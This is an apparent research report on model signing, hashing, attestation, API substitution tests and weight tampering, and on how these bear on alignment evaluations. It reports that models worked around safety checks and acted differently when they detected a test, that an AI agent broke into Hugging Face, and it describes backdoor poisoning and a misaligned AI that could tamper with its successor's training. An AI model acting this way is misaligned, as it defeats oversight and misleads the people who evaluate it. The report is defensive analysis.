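A publisher who signs with an ordinary private key has to keep it secret for years and replace it if someone steals it. Google, which helped build the software, thinks the average developer would not want to do this work and recommends Sigstore, a free signing service that ties signatures to accounts.

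Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a model is signed. The developer, or the automated system that trains the model, logs in with an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a signing key and is valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* identifies as Rekor. The log entry lets users check the signature after the certificate has expired.

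An employee with access to the right account, or a thief who took the account over, could still sign a model as the company. The log prevents them from doing it secretly, but the company has to watch the log and recognize a signature it did not intend. Sigstore therefore goes too far when it says this monitoring means a rogue employee cannot release a model as if the company had signed it.

### Which models have signatures

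Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The company describes NGC as the first major hub to offer signatures. It signs each model just before publication, so the signature would not reveal a change made between training and signing.

The catalog also has signed copies of other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on such a copy shows that NVIDIA published it, but not that its weights match Meta's.

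Users have to check these signatures themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's packaged software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums, which are similar to hashes. Checking the signature requires extra software and several manual steps, and many users will probably skip it.

Other hubs have done less. OpenSSF describes a prototype on Google's Kaggle hub that automatically signs models when their authors upload them. Authors don't have to learn anything new, which should help adoption. But a model altered before upload would also get a valid signature.

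On Hugging Face, publishers decide whether to sign their models. The AI company Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it had signed all its Command models there. Hugging Face also lets publishers sign individual changes to a repository. Its *Signing commits with GPG* explains that this proves who made a change, because without a signature people can put someone else's name on their own work.

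By late 2026, a user could verify models from some large companies, but signatures were still voluntary on the hub with the most models. Files from strangers who repackage popular models most need checking, but the original developer's signature does not cover those copies.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since they were signed, and that the signer controlled a particular key or account. Users still have to decide whether to trust that signer.

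The people who published PoisonGPT under a misspelled version of EleutherAI's name could have signed it with their own account. The signature would have been valid, and only a user who checked whether the signer was EleutherAI would have noticed the problem.

A signature also gives no assurance about how the model behaves. Google writes that signing during training and checking before every use guarantees that users can trust a model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". Even if that assumption holds, a developer may unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor from poisoned training data. A signature also doesn't make the code in pickle or Python files safe.

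A model's answers can also change while its files stay the same, because the answers depend on the software that runs the model. Modelstamp therefore records the versions of Python and of the libraries a model relies on, and warns if they differ when someone loads the model. In 14 tests, it distinguished changes to relevant libraries from changes to unrelated ones. Dhekne notes that a new library version may have no effect on a model, and that some causes of different behavior do not show up in version numbers.

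### Restoring the link after quantization

Quantizing a model changes its bytes, so the new file's hash does not match the one the developer signed. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors also makes it fail the check, even if every weight is preserved, because the hash depends on the file's exact bytes.

Whoever converts the model can sign the new file, but that signature comes from a stranger and has no connection to the developer's signature, which covers only the original file that the user does not have. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that a model may pass through several organizations this way, each of which needs to vouch for its own part.

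Signed provenance could connect the signatures. Suppose the developer has signed an original with the hash *h*₀. After quantizing it, the converter signs a statement like this:

original *h*₀ + software version + settings + sample text → new file *h*₁

The user checks the developer's signature on *h*₀ and the converter's signature on the statement, and confirms that the downloaded file's hash is *h*₁. The user now knows who made the file and what they say they made it from.

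The converter could still be lying, but anyone who doubts the statement can use it to repeat the conversion and check whether the result is also *h*₁. Without such a record, they would largely have to guess how the conversion was done. The check works only if the conversion software produces identical bytes each time, and a match does not rule out a backdoor that quantization activates.

Fine-tuning may leave part of a model unchanged. Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi's system, can hash each layer separately. If a company retrains only the last few layers, the hashes of the others should still match the original's, and an auditor can concentrate on the layers that changed. Other fine-tuning methods keep all the original weights and add a small file of new ones. Spoczynski and Melara say that checks should cover both files and the connection between them, since either file can change the model's answers.

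Most of this is not yet built into everyday tools. The OpenSSF format reserves space for extra information, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues described support for it as a future addition, which they hoped would include training data sources and the hardware used. Google also planned signed records of evaluation results. Sigstore called trusted provenance for machine learning a future step.

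### How long hashing takes

Modelstamp took 0.032 seconds to verify a 10 MiB file and 3.334 seconds to verify a 1 GiB file. At the second rate, the 16-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B would take about 8 seconds. A 1 TiB model is 1,024 times as large as a 1 GiB one, so it would take

1,024 × 3.334 ≈ 3,414 seconds, or 57 minutes

Dhekne tested nothing larger than 1 GiB, and other computers will be faster or slower. But the estimate is consistent with other reports. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds, and Spoczynski and Melara put the time for a 100-gigabyte model at several minutes.

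A company that checks a model once, after downloading it, can easily accept such a delay. The delay is harder to accept when a busy service repeats the check each time it starts another copy of the model. Gan and Ghodsi recommend checking before every use if possible, because an insider can alter a file after its first check. They cite the ByteDance intern as an example.

Ordinary hashing is slow partly because it processes a file in order. It combines each block of the file with the result from the previous block, so it cannot start on the last block until it has finished all the others.

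Sentry can instead use a Merkle tree. For a file with four blocks, it first computes a hash for each block, *h*₁ to *h*₄. It then combines them in pairs:

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)

final hash = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

The first four calculations do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU), which can do thousands of calculations at once, can do them in parallel. If someone later changes the third block, Sentry has to recompute only *h*₃, *h*₃₄ and the final hash.

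Sentry also offers lattice hashing, which adds the blocks' hashes together and discards any overflow beyond a fixed size. When a block changes, the program subtracts the block's old hash from the total and adds the new one. Each hash must cover the block's position as well as its contents, because otherwise an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing the total.

For models, Sentry was up to 269 times as fast as a baseline that used an ordinary processor. A speedup that large would cut the 57-minute check to about 13 seconds, but this is only an illustration, because 269 is the best result and the two studies used different computers. The publisher and user must also agree on a hashing method, since a Merkle tree and ordinary SHA-256 give different hashes for the same file.

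Spoczynski and Melara at Intel also developed GPU hashing. They write that it reduces signing time from minutes to seconds, which fits Sentry's results. They also mention a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would require processing over a terabyte per second. That is about the speed they give for a GPU only reading its memory, so the delay figure is best treated as a goal.

### If someone breaks into the hub

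Signatures are particularly useful if an intruder gains control of a hub. The intruder could replace a model and the hash on its page, but could not forge the developer's signature without the developer's key or account. HiddenLayer's attack on the conversion service showed that one weak part of a hub can put many models at risk.

But users need a trustworthy way to recognize the developer's signature. NVIDIA instructs users to download its public certificate from the same catalog service that supplies the models. If that service is breached, a user who downloads the certificate again for every check is less protected than one who compares it with a copy saved earlier.

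The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face made this a practical concern. In its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that people host on the site). It also reported that it had checked its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and found them clean.

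The company later published a detailed timeline. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its conclusion that five datasets were the only customer content accessed and that "no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected".

The second statement is firmer than the first, and together they are good evidence that the hosted models were unharmed, but both depend on Hugging Face's own records. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the case, notes that finding no unauthorized package does not prove that the intruder was unable to publish one. A user with a developer's signature from before the intrusion could check a model without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

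### From the file on disk to the model in memory

A program often checks a model file on disk and then reads it into memory as a separate step. An intruder who replaces the file between the two steps can make the program load an unapproved model. Sentry narrows this gap by hashing the weights once they are in the GPU's memory.

Sentry relies on the user's computer being secure. An attacker who controls that computer could change the weights after the check or make the program report a false result. For the same reason, an outside customer cannot rely on a company's claim alone that its server passed the check.

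Attestation is meant to provide better evidence. The processor creates a protected area that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or alter. As software and weights load there, the system records their hashes. The hardware uses a built-in key to sign the record and a new random number from the customer, so the server cannot reuse an old answer. The customer compares the hashes with those of the approved software and model.

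*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes protected hardware as a way to prove which model a service runs, but notes trade-offs between security, speed and providers' willingness to adopt it. Large models run mainly on GPUs, so protecting only the main processor is not enough. Intel has a specification for extending the protected area to a GPU, and Spoczynski and Melara designed their system with it in mind. In their 2025 comparison, GPU hashing was available immediately, while hardware attestation and tamper-proof checking had to wait for the newer hardware.

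Attestation usually covers what a machine loaded, so it may not reveal a later change. It must also cover everything that affects the model's answers. If it covers the weights but not the chat template, a customer could receive a valid attestation for a model with a hidden instruction in its template.

### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Many people use open-weight models that run on another company's servers. They send and receive text through an API, so they have no model file to hash. The provider could save money by secretly answering some requests with a smaller model.

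In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tried to detect changes to a running model from its answers alone. They collected answers from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets differed more than chance would explain. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across several kinds of changes. When they applied it to 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, 11 gave answers that did not match those from Meta's published weights.

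The 11 providers were not necessarily cheating. Gao and colleagues mention that a provider might quantize a model, fine-tune it or add a hidden watermark to its text, perhaps without telling customers. Customers would then not get quite the model they expected, but the provider's reason could be speed or an added feature.

A dishonest provider might also recognize a test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that if a test uses unusual prompts, the provider can send them to the real model and everything else to the substitute. Its method compares one answer from the service with many from a trusted copy. If the models are the same, the service's answer should be equally likely to rank anywhere among the others.

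The newest of these tests, *API-TAIL* (2026), tries to separate substitution from a provider's ordinary choices. Its developers, at TokenRhythm Technologies, start with how surprising an answer is to a trusted copy of the advertised model. Each token's surprise, *s*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave it. They add this up over the answer, subtract the expected total and divide by the standard deviation:

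*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the expected surprise is 40, the standard deviation is 5 and the actual surprise is 60, then *z* is 4. API-TAIL counts answers with a *z* above 3 as unusual.

Honest providers can also affect these scores, for example by choosing a different temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. A temperature change shifts the scores of the whole batch, while a substitute model produces individual odd answers. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero before counting the unusual answers. To set the limit on unusual answers, the developers ran the real model locally with 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and used the limit from the most irregular one.

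They tested this on 26 services they considered honest, offering either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. With 200 requests per test, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9 percent. They then replaced 10 percent of the answers with another model's. The table shows how often API-TAIL detected some of these substitutions.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, default settings |
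|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The rate was at least 69 percent in 13 of the 16 combinations. API-TAIL clearly failed only with the older Qwen model on its developer's own service. Doubling the number of requests did not help, and even when that model produced a quarter of the answers, API-TAIL detected it only 7 percent of the time.

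In the developers' experiments, the two older tests detected none of the 10 percent substitutions. This does not contradict Gao and colleagues' 77.4 percent. They compared each service with one reference, whereas every test in the API-TAIL experiments had to tolerate many legitimate settings, which makes small differences harder to detect. The developers also adapted the older tests for their comparison.

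The false alarm rate is accurate only if the 26 services were honest. API-TAIL's developers judged this from the providers' descriptions and a short check of their settings, so they could have included a provider that was secretly substituting a model. The rate also depends on the range of settings the test treats as legitimate. If that range had left out the settings that discourage repeated words, the test would have failed the service run by a model's own developer.

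API-TAIL costs less than 16 cents in API charges for 200 requests, which is cheap enough for regular use. The user also needs a GPU to run a trusted copy of the weights, so the method cannot check a model whose weights are secret.

It is also a poor way to look for a backdoor, because a backdoored copy could answer all 200 test prompts exactly as the original would.

### Memory faults that alter weights

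Weights can also change after a program that hasn't been tampered with has loaded the right file. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some parts of memory so rapidly that nearby charges leak and bits flip. This lets the program alter data it has no permission to change.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to use Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby rows of memory, on an NVIDIA GPU. They caused eight bit flips on an A6000. With a single flip per model, they reduced the accuracy of five image recognition models by 56 to 80 percentage points.

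Changing one bit can greatly change a weight because of how computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format uses five bits for an exponent, which sets the number's size. Changing the highest of these bits from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.70 becomes about 45,900, which can overwhelm everything else in the calculation.

In Lin and colleagues' bit-flip experiment, the attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, as can happen when a cloud company shares GPUs among customers, and the GPU's error correction had to be off. The attack made the models less accurate but didn't give them new behavior chosen by the attacker. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which bit flips added backdoors, so this may be possible too, and a backdoor would be much harder to notice than a sudden drop in accuracy.

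NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction, which can repair one wrong bit in a small group and detect two. This was enough to stop the early attacks. In September 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues) reported a much stronger attack. With error correction off, it caused about 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four types of GPU, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the GPUHammer experiments.

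With so many flips, several sometimes occur in the same group. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack crashed the GPU about once an hour. The researchers also showed that an attacker could gain administrator privileges on the computer. They did not change a model in that experiment, but someone with those privileges could replace its weights directly.

The GPUThor study tested four workstation GPUs, all with the same kind of memory. Many of the GPUs that companies use for the largest models have a different kind, so the results do not show that those are equally vulnerable. The attacker also needs to run a program on the victim's GPU, so a company that does not share its GPUs with strangers avoids the simplest version of the attack.

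A bit flip in memory leaves the file on disk unchanged, so its signature remains valid. An attestation made when the model loaded would also look normal. Hashing the weights again in GPU memory would reveal the change, and fast methods such as Sentry's make regular checks more practical. The service could then reload the model from its verified file, but customers might have received altered answers since the last check.

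## What alignment evaluations assume about the deployed model

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Testers might check whether it deceives users, helps with harmful requests, or breaks rules to finish a task. They use the results to predict how the model will behave once people use it, so they have to draw conclusions about the running model from the one they tested.

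Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stated this inference when it launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It reported the alignment results for Mythos and wrote that the level of alignment of Fable, which has more safeguards against misuse, "will be similar" because both products run the same underlying model. The inference is reasonable when one company runs both products from the same weights, but less so for a copy that strangers have repackaged.

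### Five premises

Suppose a model behaved well in its tests. Anyone who concludes that the deployed model will also behave well is assuming that:

1. The deployed model has the same weights as the tested model.
2. Its precision, chat template, accompanying code and settings are also the same, or someone has tested the effect of the differences.
3. Nothing alters the model after it loads.
4. The tested model had no dormant backdoor.
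5. The tests covered the conditions in which people use the model.

The first and third premises concern integrity, but the second does only in part. An attacker who edits the template makes the second premise false, but so does a company that chooses a lower precision without testing the result. A dormant backdoor may come from tampering with the training data, but a perfect copy of the approved files still contains it. Whether the tests resemble real use is unrelated to integrity.

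That last premise can fail even for a preserved model, because some bad behavior is too rare to appear in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's tests, describes cases in which the model worked around safety checks during use inside the company. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, a tester who examined 1,000 similar outputs would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no cases (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

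A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during the model's alignment audit, it found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would be much like one with a backdoor triggered by the absence of a test, except that nobody would have planted it.

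### Which protections support the premises

A signature supports the premise about weights, but it leaves a gap between the tests and the signature. The results apply to a downloaded model if three sets of files are identical:

*H*(tested files) = *H*(signed files) = *H*(loaded files)

A user who checks the signature before loading a model confirms that the files are the ones the lab signed, but not that the lab signed the same files it tested. The lab could let users check this too by printing the tested files' hashes in its evaluation report.

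A signature on the whole artifact also supports the assumption that the deployed template, code and settings are the ones that were evaluated. It can't cover what the user adds later, such as instructions to the model, tools, or the program that runs it, and these additions can greatly affect the model's behavior. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat website, the site's safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests. A business that uses the same weights without those instructions should not expect the same improvement.

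Developers sometimes leave protections out of a test on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the safeguards that the company adds in production. The results therefore describe a different system from the one customers use. They probably make the deployed system look worse than it is, which is safer than making it look better.

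Data-only formats and repeated hashing both support the assumption that nothing alters the model after loading. Neither covers every case, because an attacker who gets code in by another route can leave the weights unchanged and replace the functions around them, a technique used in Sleepy Pickle.

The premise about backdoors has the weakest support. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. It also cites an attack on fine-tuning data that evaded a language model used as a filter, even though the researchers had told that model exactly how the attack worked. A lab can therefore check its training data carefully and still sign a model with a backdoor.

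The table compares the protections. "Yes" means a protection can establish the premise if people use it correctly, and "partly" means it covers some of the ways the premise could fail.

| Protection | Same weights | Same or tested template, code and settings | No change after loading | No dormant backdoor | Tests match real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only format or restricted loader | No | No | Partly | No | No |
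| Scanner for malicious code | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Signature covering every file | Yes, if the lab signed what it tested | Partly | No | No | No |
| Signed record of a conversion | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Attestation at loading | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Repeated hashing of weights in memory | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Backdoor scanner or probe | No | No | No | Partly | No |
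| Testing the exact system that will run | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Monitoring the system in use | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Cryptography is most useful for verifying the weights, which requires checking whether two files are equal. No protection in the table fully establishes any of the last three premises. Monitoring is relevant to more of them than any other protection, but it may reveal a problem only after the model has harmed someone.

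### From a signed model to a shop's agent

Suppose a lab tests a small open-weight model as a chat assistant, with 16-bit weights and the lab's own template. The model is honest and refuses harmful requests. The lab publishes it in safetensors with a signature covering every file. A volunteer then converts it to a 4-bit GGUF file, and the shop from earlier examples runs that file as an agent that can look up orders and issue refunds.

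After the first step, the assurances are fairly strong. Anyone who downloads the lab's files and checks the signature knows they have what the lab published. If the lab signed the same files it tested, the test results apply to those files when they run as a chat assistant at 16 bits with the lab's template and settings, but if the lab trained the model a little more before signing, the results apply to an earlier model.

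The signature doesn't cover the volunteer's converted file, and the lab never tested the rounded weights. Rounding may have little effect on an honestly trained model, but Egashira and colleagues built models that behaved well at full precision and badly when rounded to 4 bits. The volunteer could also have fine-tuned the model before rounding it or added an instruction to its template.

After the conversion, the shop can still verify the template by comparing the text in the GGUF file with the signed original. If the two are identical, the volunteer has not tampered with the template. The shop can't check the weights with such a simple comparison. Unless the volunteer published a record that lets someone repeat the conversion, the shop has only the volunteer's word that the weights weren't tampered with.

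The shop's own changes then weaken the premise about test coverage. The lab tested a model that could only write text, but the shop's agent can send money. It follows the shop's instructions, reads customers' messages, and may face people trying to trick it into giving refunds. The shop also runs the model in a different program from the lab's, perhaps in a process that also loads an old pickle file. Even if every weight had remained the same, the lab's chat tests would be weak evidence of how the agent handles refunds.

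By this point, the shop knows that a lab tested a related model under other conditions and was satisfied with it. This is still somewhat useful, because a model that deceived testers in ordinary conversation would be a poor choice for an agent. But it is much less assurance than the shop's managers might infer from the lab's signature.

The shop could recover some of the lost assurance with little effort. It could quantize the signed original itself, so that it no longer has to trust the volunteer. It could then test the finished agent on realistic refund requests, record the hash of the tested file, and check the file against that hash each time the agent starts. If the agent handled 300 representative requests without an error, its true error rate on such requests would probably be below 1 percent, because an agent that failed 1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance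 of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

These tests would replace the lab's results for refunds only. The shop would still depend on the lab for evidence about rarer problems, such as deception. It would also have no protection against a backdoor whose trigger did not appear in the 300 requests.

### Closed models behind an API

With a closed model, one company trains and tests the model, stores the weights and runs the service. This removes most of the dangers of repackaging by volunteers, but customers have no files to check. Whether the integrity premises hold depends on the company's employees and its build systems, the software that turns a trained model into a running service.

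A single set of weights can reach customers in several forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with different safeguards and an optional mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. A faster mode may give exactly the same answers, but a customer can't confirm this by inspecting the weights. The company's engineers have to know that the change is harmless or test whether it is.

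Closed models also have variants with different weights. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed models that it or its customers had fine-tuned, and marked their alignment "Not evaluated". It explained that people used these models only on a small scale and that they presumably had similar capabilities to the originals. It had evaluated one version from a group of models with extra training for national security work, and the results were roughly in line with the ordinary model's. It listed the alignment of the others in the group as unknown. The test results for the originals did not strictly apply to any of these variants, even though nobody had tampered with them.

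Insiders are the most obvious tampering threat to a closed model. The same risk report lists ten controls on access to Anthropic's weights. Some mainly prevent theft, such as limits on how fast data can leave the network. Others would also hinder tampering, such as a rule that a second employee must approve access. But Anthropic wrote that these protections were not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These employees are the best placed to change a model. The protections were also not designed to stop state attackers with highly advanced methods.

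Banerjee and Aarne consider it moderately likely that insiders will attempt such an attack. They are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need. An executive could order staff to train a model that serves the executive's own interests. If the company then tested, signed and deployed that model in the normal way, every hash would match.

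Outside evaluators can reduce the need to trust a company, but they usually don't see the weights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had ten business days of API access to Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR was assessing the model's ability to do AI research, but an alignment evaluator with the same access would also be unable to tell which file produces the API's answers.

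Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had even narrower access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on the company's internal version of its August 2026 report, though they expected different terms in future. A review like this can find weak reasoning in a safety argument, but it can't establish that customers are using the same weights the argument is based on.

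### How evaluation reports identify the tested model

Model names are too imprecise to identify a file. A developer saves many snapshots of a model during training and may also make special versions for testing, such as one without safeguards. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 states that its evaluations used "the final snapshots" unless otherwise specified, and that each section indicates whether the company tested Mythos or Fable. This helpfully separates the release version from earlier ones, but the statement gives no hash, so others cannot use it to check whether a particular file is the model that was tested.

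Outside tests often have to start before a model is finished. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23, which was 47 days before the model's release on November 9. METR calls the snapshot "Model 3 Early" in a related report, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic continued to develop the model afterward. Early testing gives the developer time to fix problems, but each later change makes the results less directly applicable to the released model.

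A published hash would be useful even for secret weights, because it would commit the company to one exact set of files while revealing practically nothing about the weights. In a dispute, an auditor with access could check whether the company had tested the model it deployed. The hash would also have to cover the template, configuration and serving code, or the auditor could confirm only that the weights were the same.

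### Theft and alteration in safety frameworks

Most public guidance on protecting weights began with theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND's main report on the subject, examines how to protect weights from theft by a variety of attackers. It identifies 38 ways to attack and defines five levels of security, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A 2026 RAND report also focuses on secrecy, extending this framework to the secret methods companies use to build their models.

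Restricting access to the weights helps prevent both theft and alteration, but the two threats also need some different defenses. A thief has to move a very large file out of the company, so limits on outgoing data are useful. A saboteur might change only a small part of the file and move nothing out. Detecting that change requires a trusted record of the original, which doesn't prevent theft.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that no framework comparable to RAND's exists for integrity. RAND's AI security tool, a list of recommended measures, does include regularly verifying the integrity of weights. RAND also recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights, to prevent both theft and tampering. These few measures are sensible, but they are much less than a set of security levels designed for different kinds of saboteur.

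Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also deals mostly with theft and misuse, but it mentions alteration. It recommends that, once AI could replace rare experts in weapons development, developers be able to argue that attackers could not cause a catastrophe through "unauthorized access to or modification of models". This recommendation is for the whole industry and is separate from the company's own plans, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. The main concern appears to be that someone will remove a model's safeguards and misuse it, rather than secretly change the model that customers receive.

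The policy goes further for AI that could automate most AI research. Anthropic recommends protecting such AI against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including any who might modify models without permission. It wants internal controls to apply even to a company's chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems, and for training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. These searches could expose tampering during training if the saboteur can't also change the logs.

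The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

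The Code covers some forms of alteration. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the Code's measures against insiders include background checks on people who can read or write unreleased weights, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. A saboteur needs write access, so the background checks address sabotage as well as theft. But because they concern unreleased weights, they don't help someone who downloads a public model after a stranger has converted it.

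The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also exempts developers from the independent evaluation they normally have to arrange if their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. To qualify, the two models must have similar benchmark results and other characteristics, such as architecture. The exemption may be reasonable for two models from the same company that haven't been tampered with. But these criteria would be a poor test for tampering, because a model with a backdoor can have the same architecture and almost the same scores as the original. Egashira and colleagues' quantization attack, for example, barely changed a model's score on general knowledge.

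### How much integrity matters

One view is that every assurance about a model's behavior depends on the integrity of the deployed model. Test results describe a particular model running in a particular way. If someone replaces that model, the results don't apply to the replacement, however good the tests were. Better alignment research can't solve this problem, because an attacker can wait until the research is finished and then change the file.

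The opposing view is that tampering is a minor concern beside misalignment that a model learns in training. Most of the worrying behavior that developers report comes from models that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has tampered with. Anthropic recently raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes about twelve pages to arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and less than a page to arguing that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

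A simple calculation shows where these views conflict. Let *t* be the chance that tampering has made the deployed model behave badly, and *m* the chance that a model behaves badly in use even though nobody tampered with it and it passed its tests. Then

chance of bad behavior = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *m*

Suppose *m* is 2 percent. If *t* is 0.01 percent, the total is 2.01 percent, and preventing all tampering would hardly change it. If *t* is also 2 percent, the total is nearly 4 percent, and preventing all tampering would roughly halve it. Integrity is logically necessary in both cases, but tampering is a large part of the practical risk only in the second.

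Nobody has good estimates of either number. Düzgün's scan of templates found malicious ones in about 0.002 percent of GGUF repositories. The true rate of tampering is higher, since the scan will have missed some attacks. Even so, the second view is probably right about deliberate tampering for an ordinary user. The average is a much weaker guide to the risk for a bank or a government department, because an attacker may target it specifically and work to alter its model.

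Banerjee and Aarne believe that integrity deserves far more attention, but they consider direct edits to weights a lower priority than poisoned training data. They argue that crude edits, such as adding random noise, make a model noticeably worse than the snapshots its developer saved during training. This is true, but the argument is less convincing for careful edits, since PoisonGPT's false fact barely affected its benchmark score and most people who download a model have no training records to compare it with. Banerjee and Aarne are more worried that an attacker will train a poisoned model separately and swap it for the real one, and they recommend signed snapshots as a defense.

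Innocent changes to a model are far more common than attacks. Quantized copies from different publishers are rarely identical, and users add their own instructions and tools. So even without an attacker, it is often wrong to assume that the deployed system is the same as the tested one, or that someone has tested the differences. Most organizations will benefit more from testing the system they actually run than from looking for tampering.

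A low probability of tampering is a good reason not to spend heavily on preventing it, but checking integrity is still worthwhile because it takes so little effort. Hashing a small model takes seconds, less time than downloading it, whereas nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment with any amount of effort.

The two problems may also become harder to separate. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned AI could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its goals. Anthropic's February risk report considers the similar possibility that a model could poison the training data of later models. OpenAI's models have already broken into Hugging Face, where models are stored, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. If an AI system with access to a lab's training data or weights became misaligned, the lab would need integrity checks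 to protect its next model from that system.
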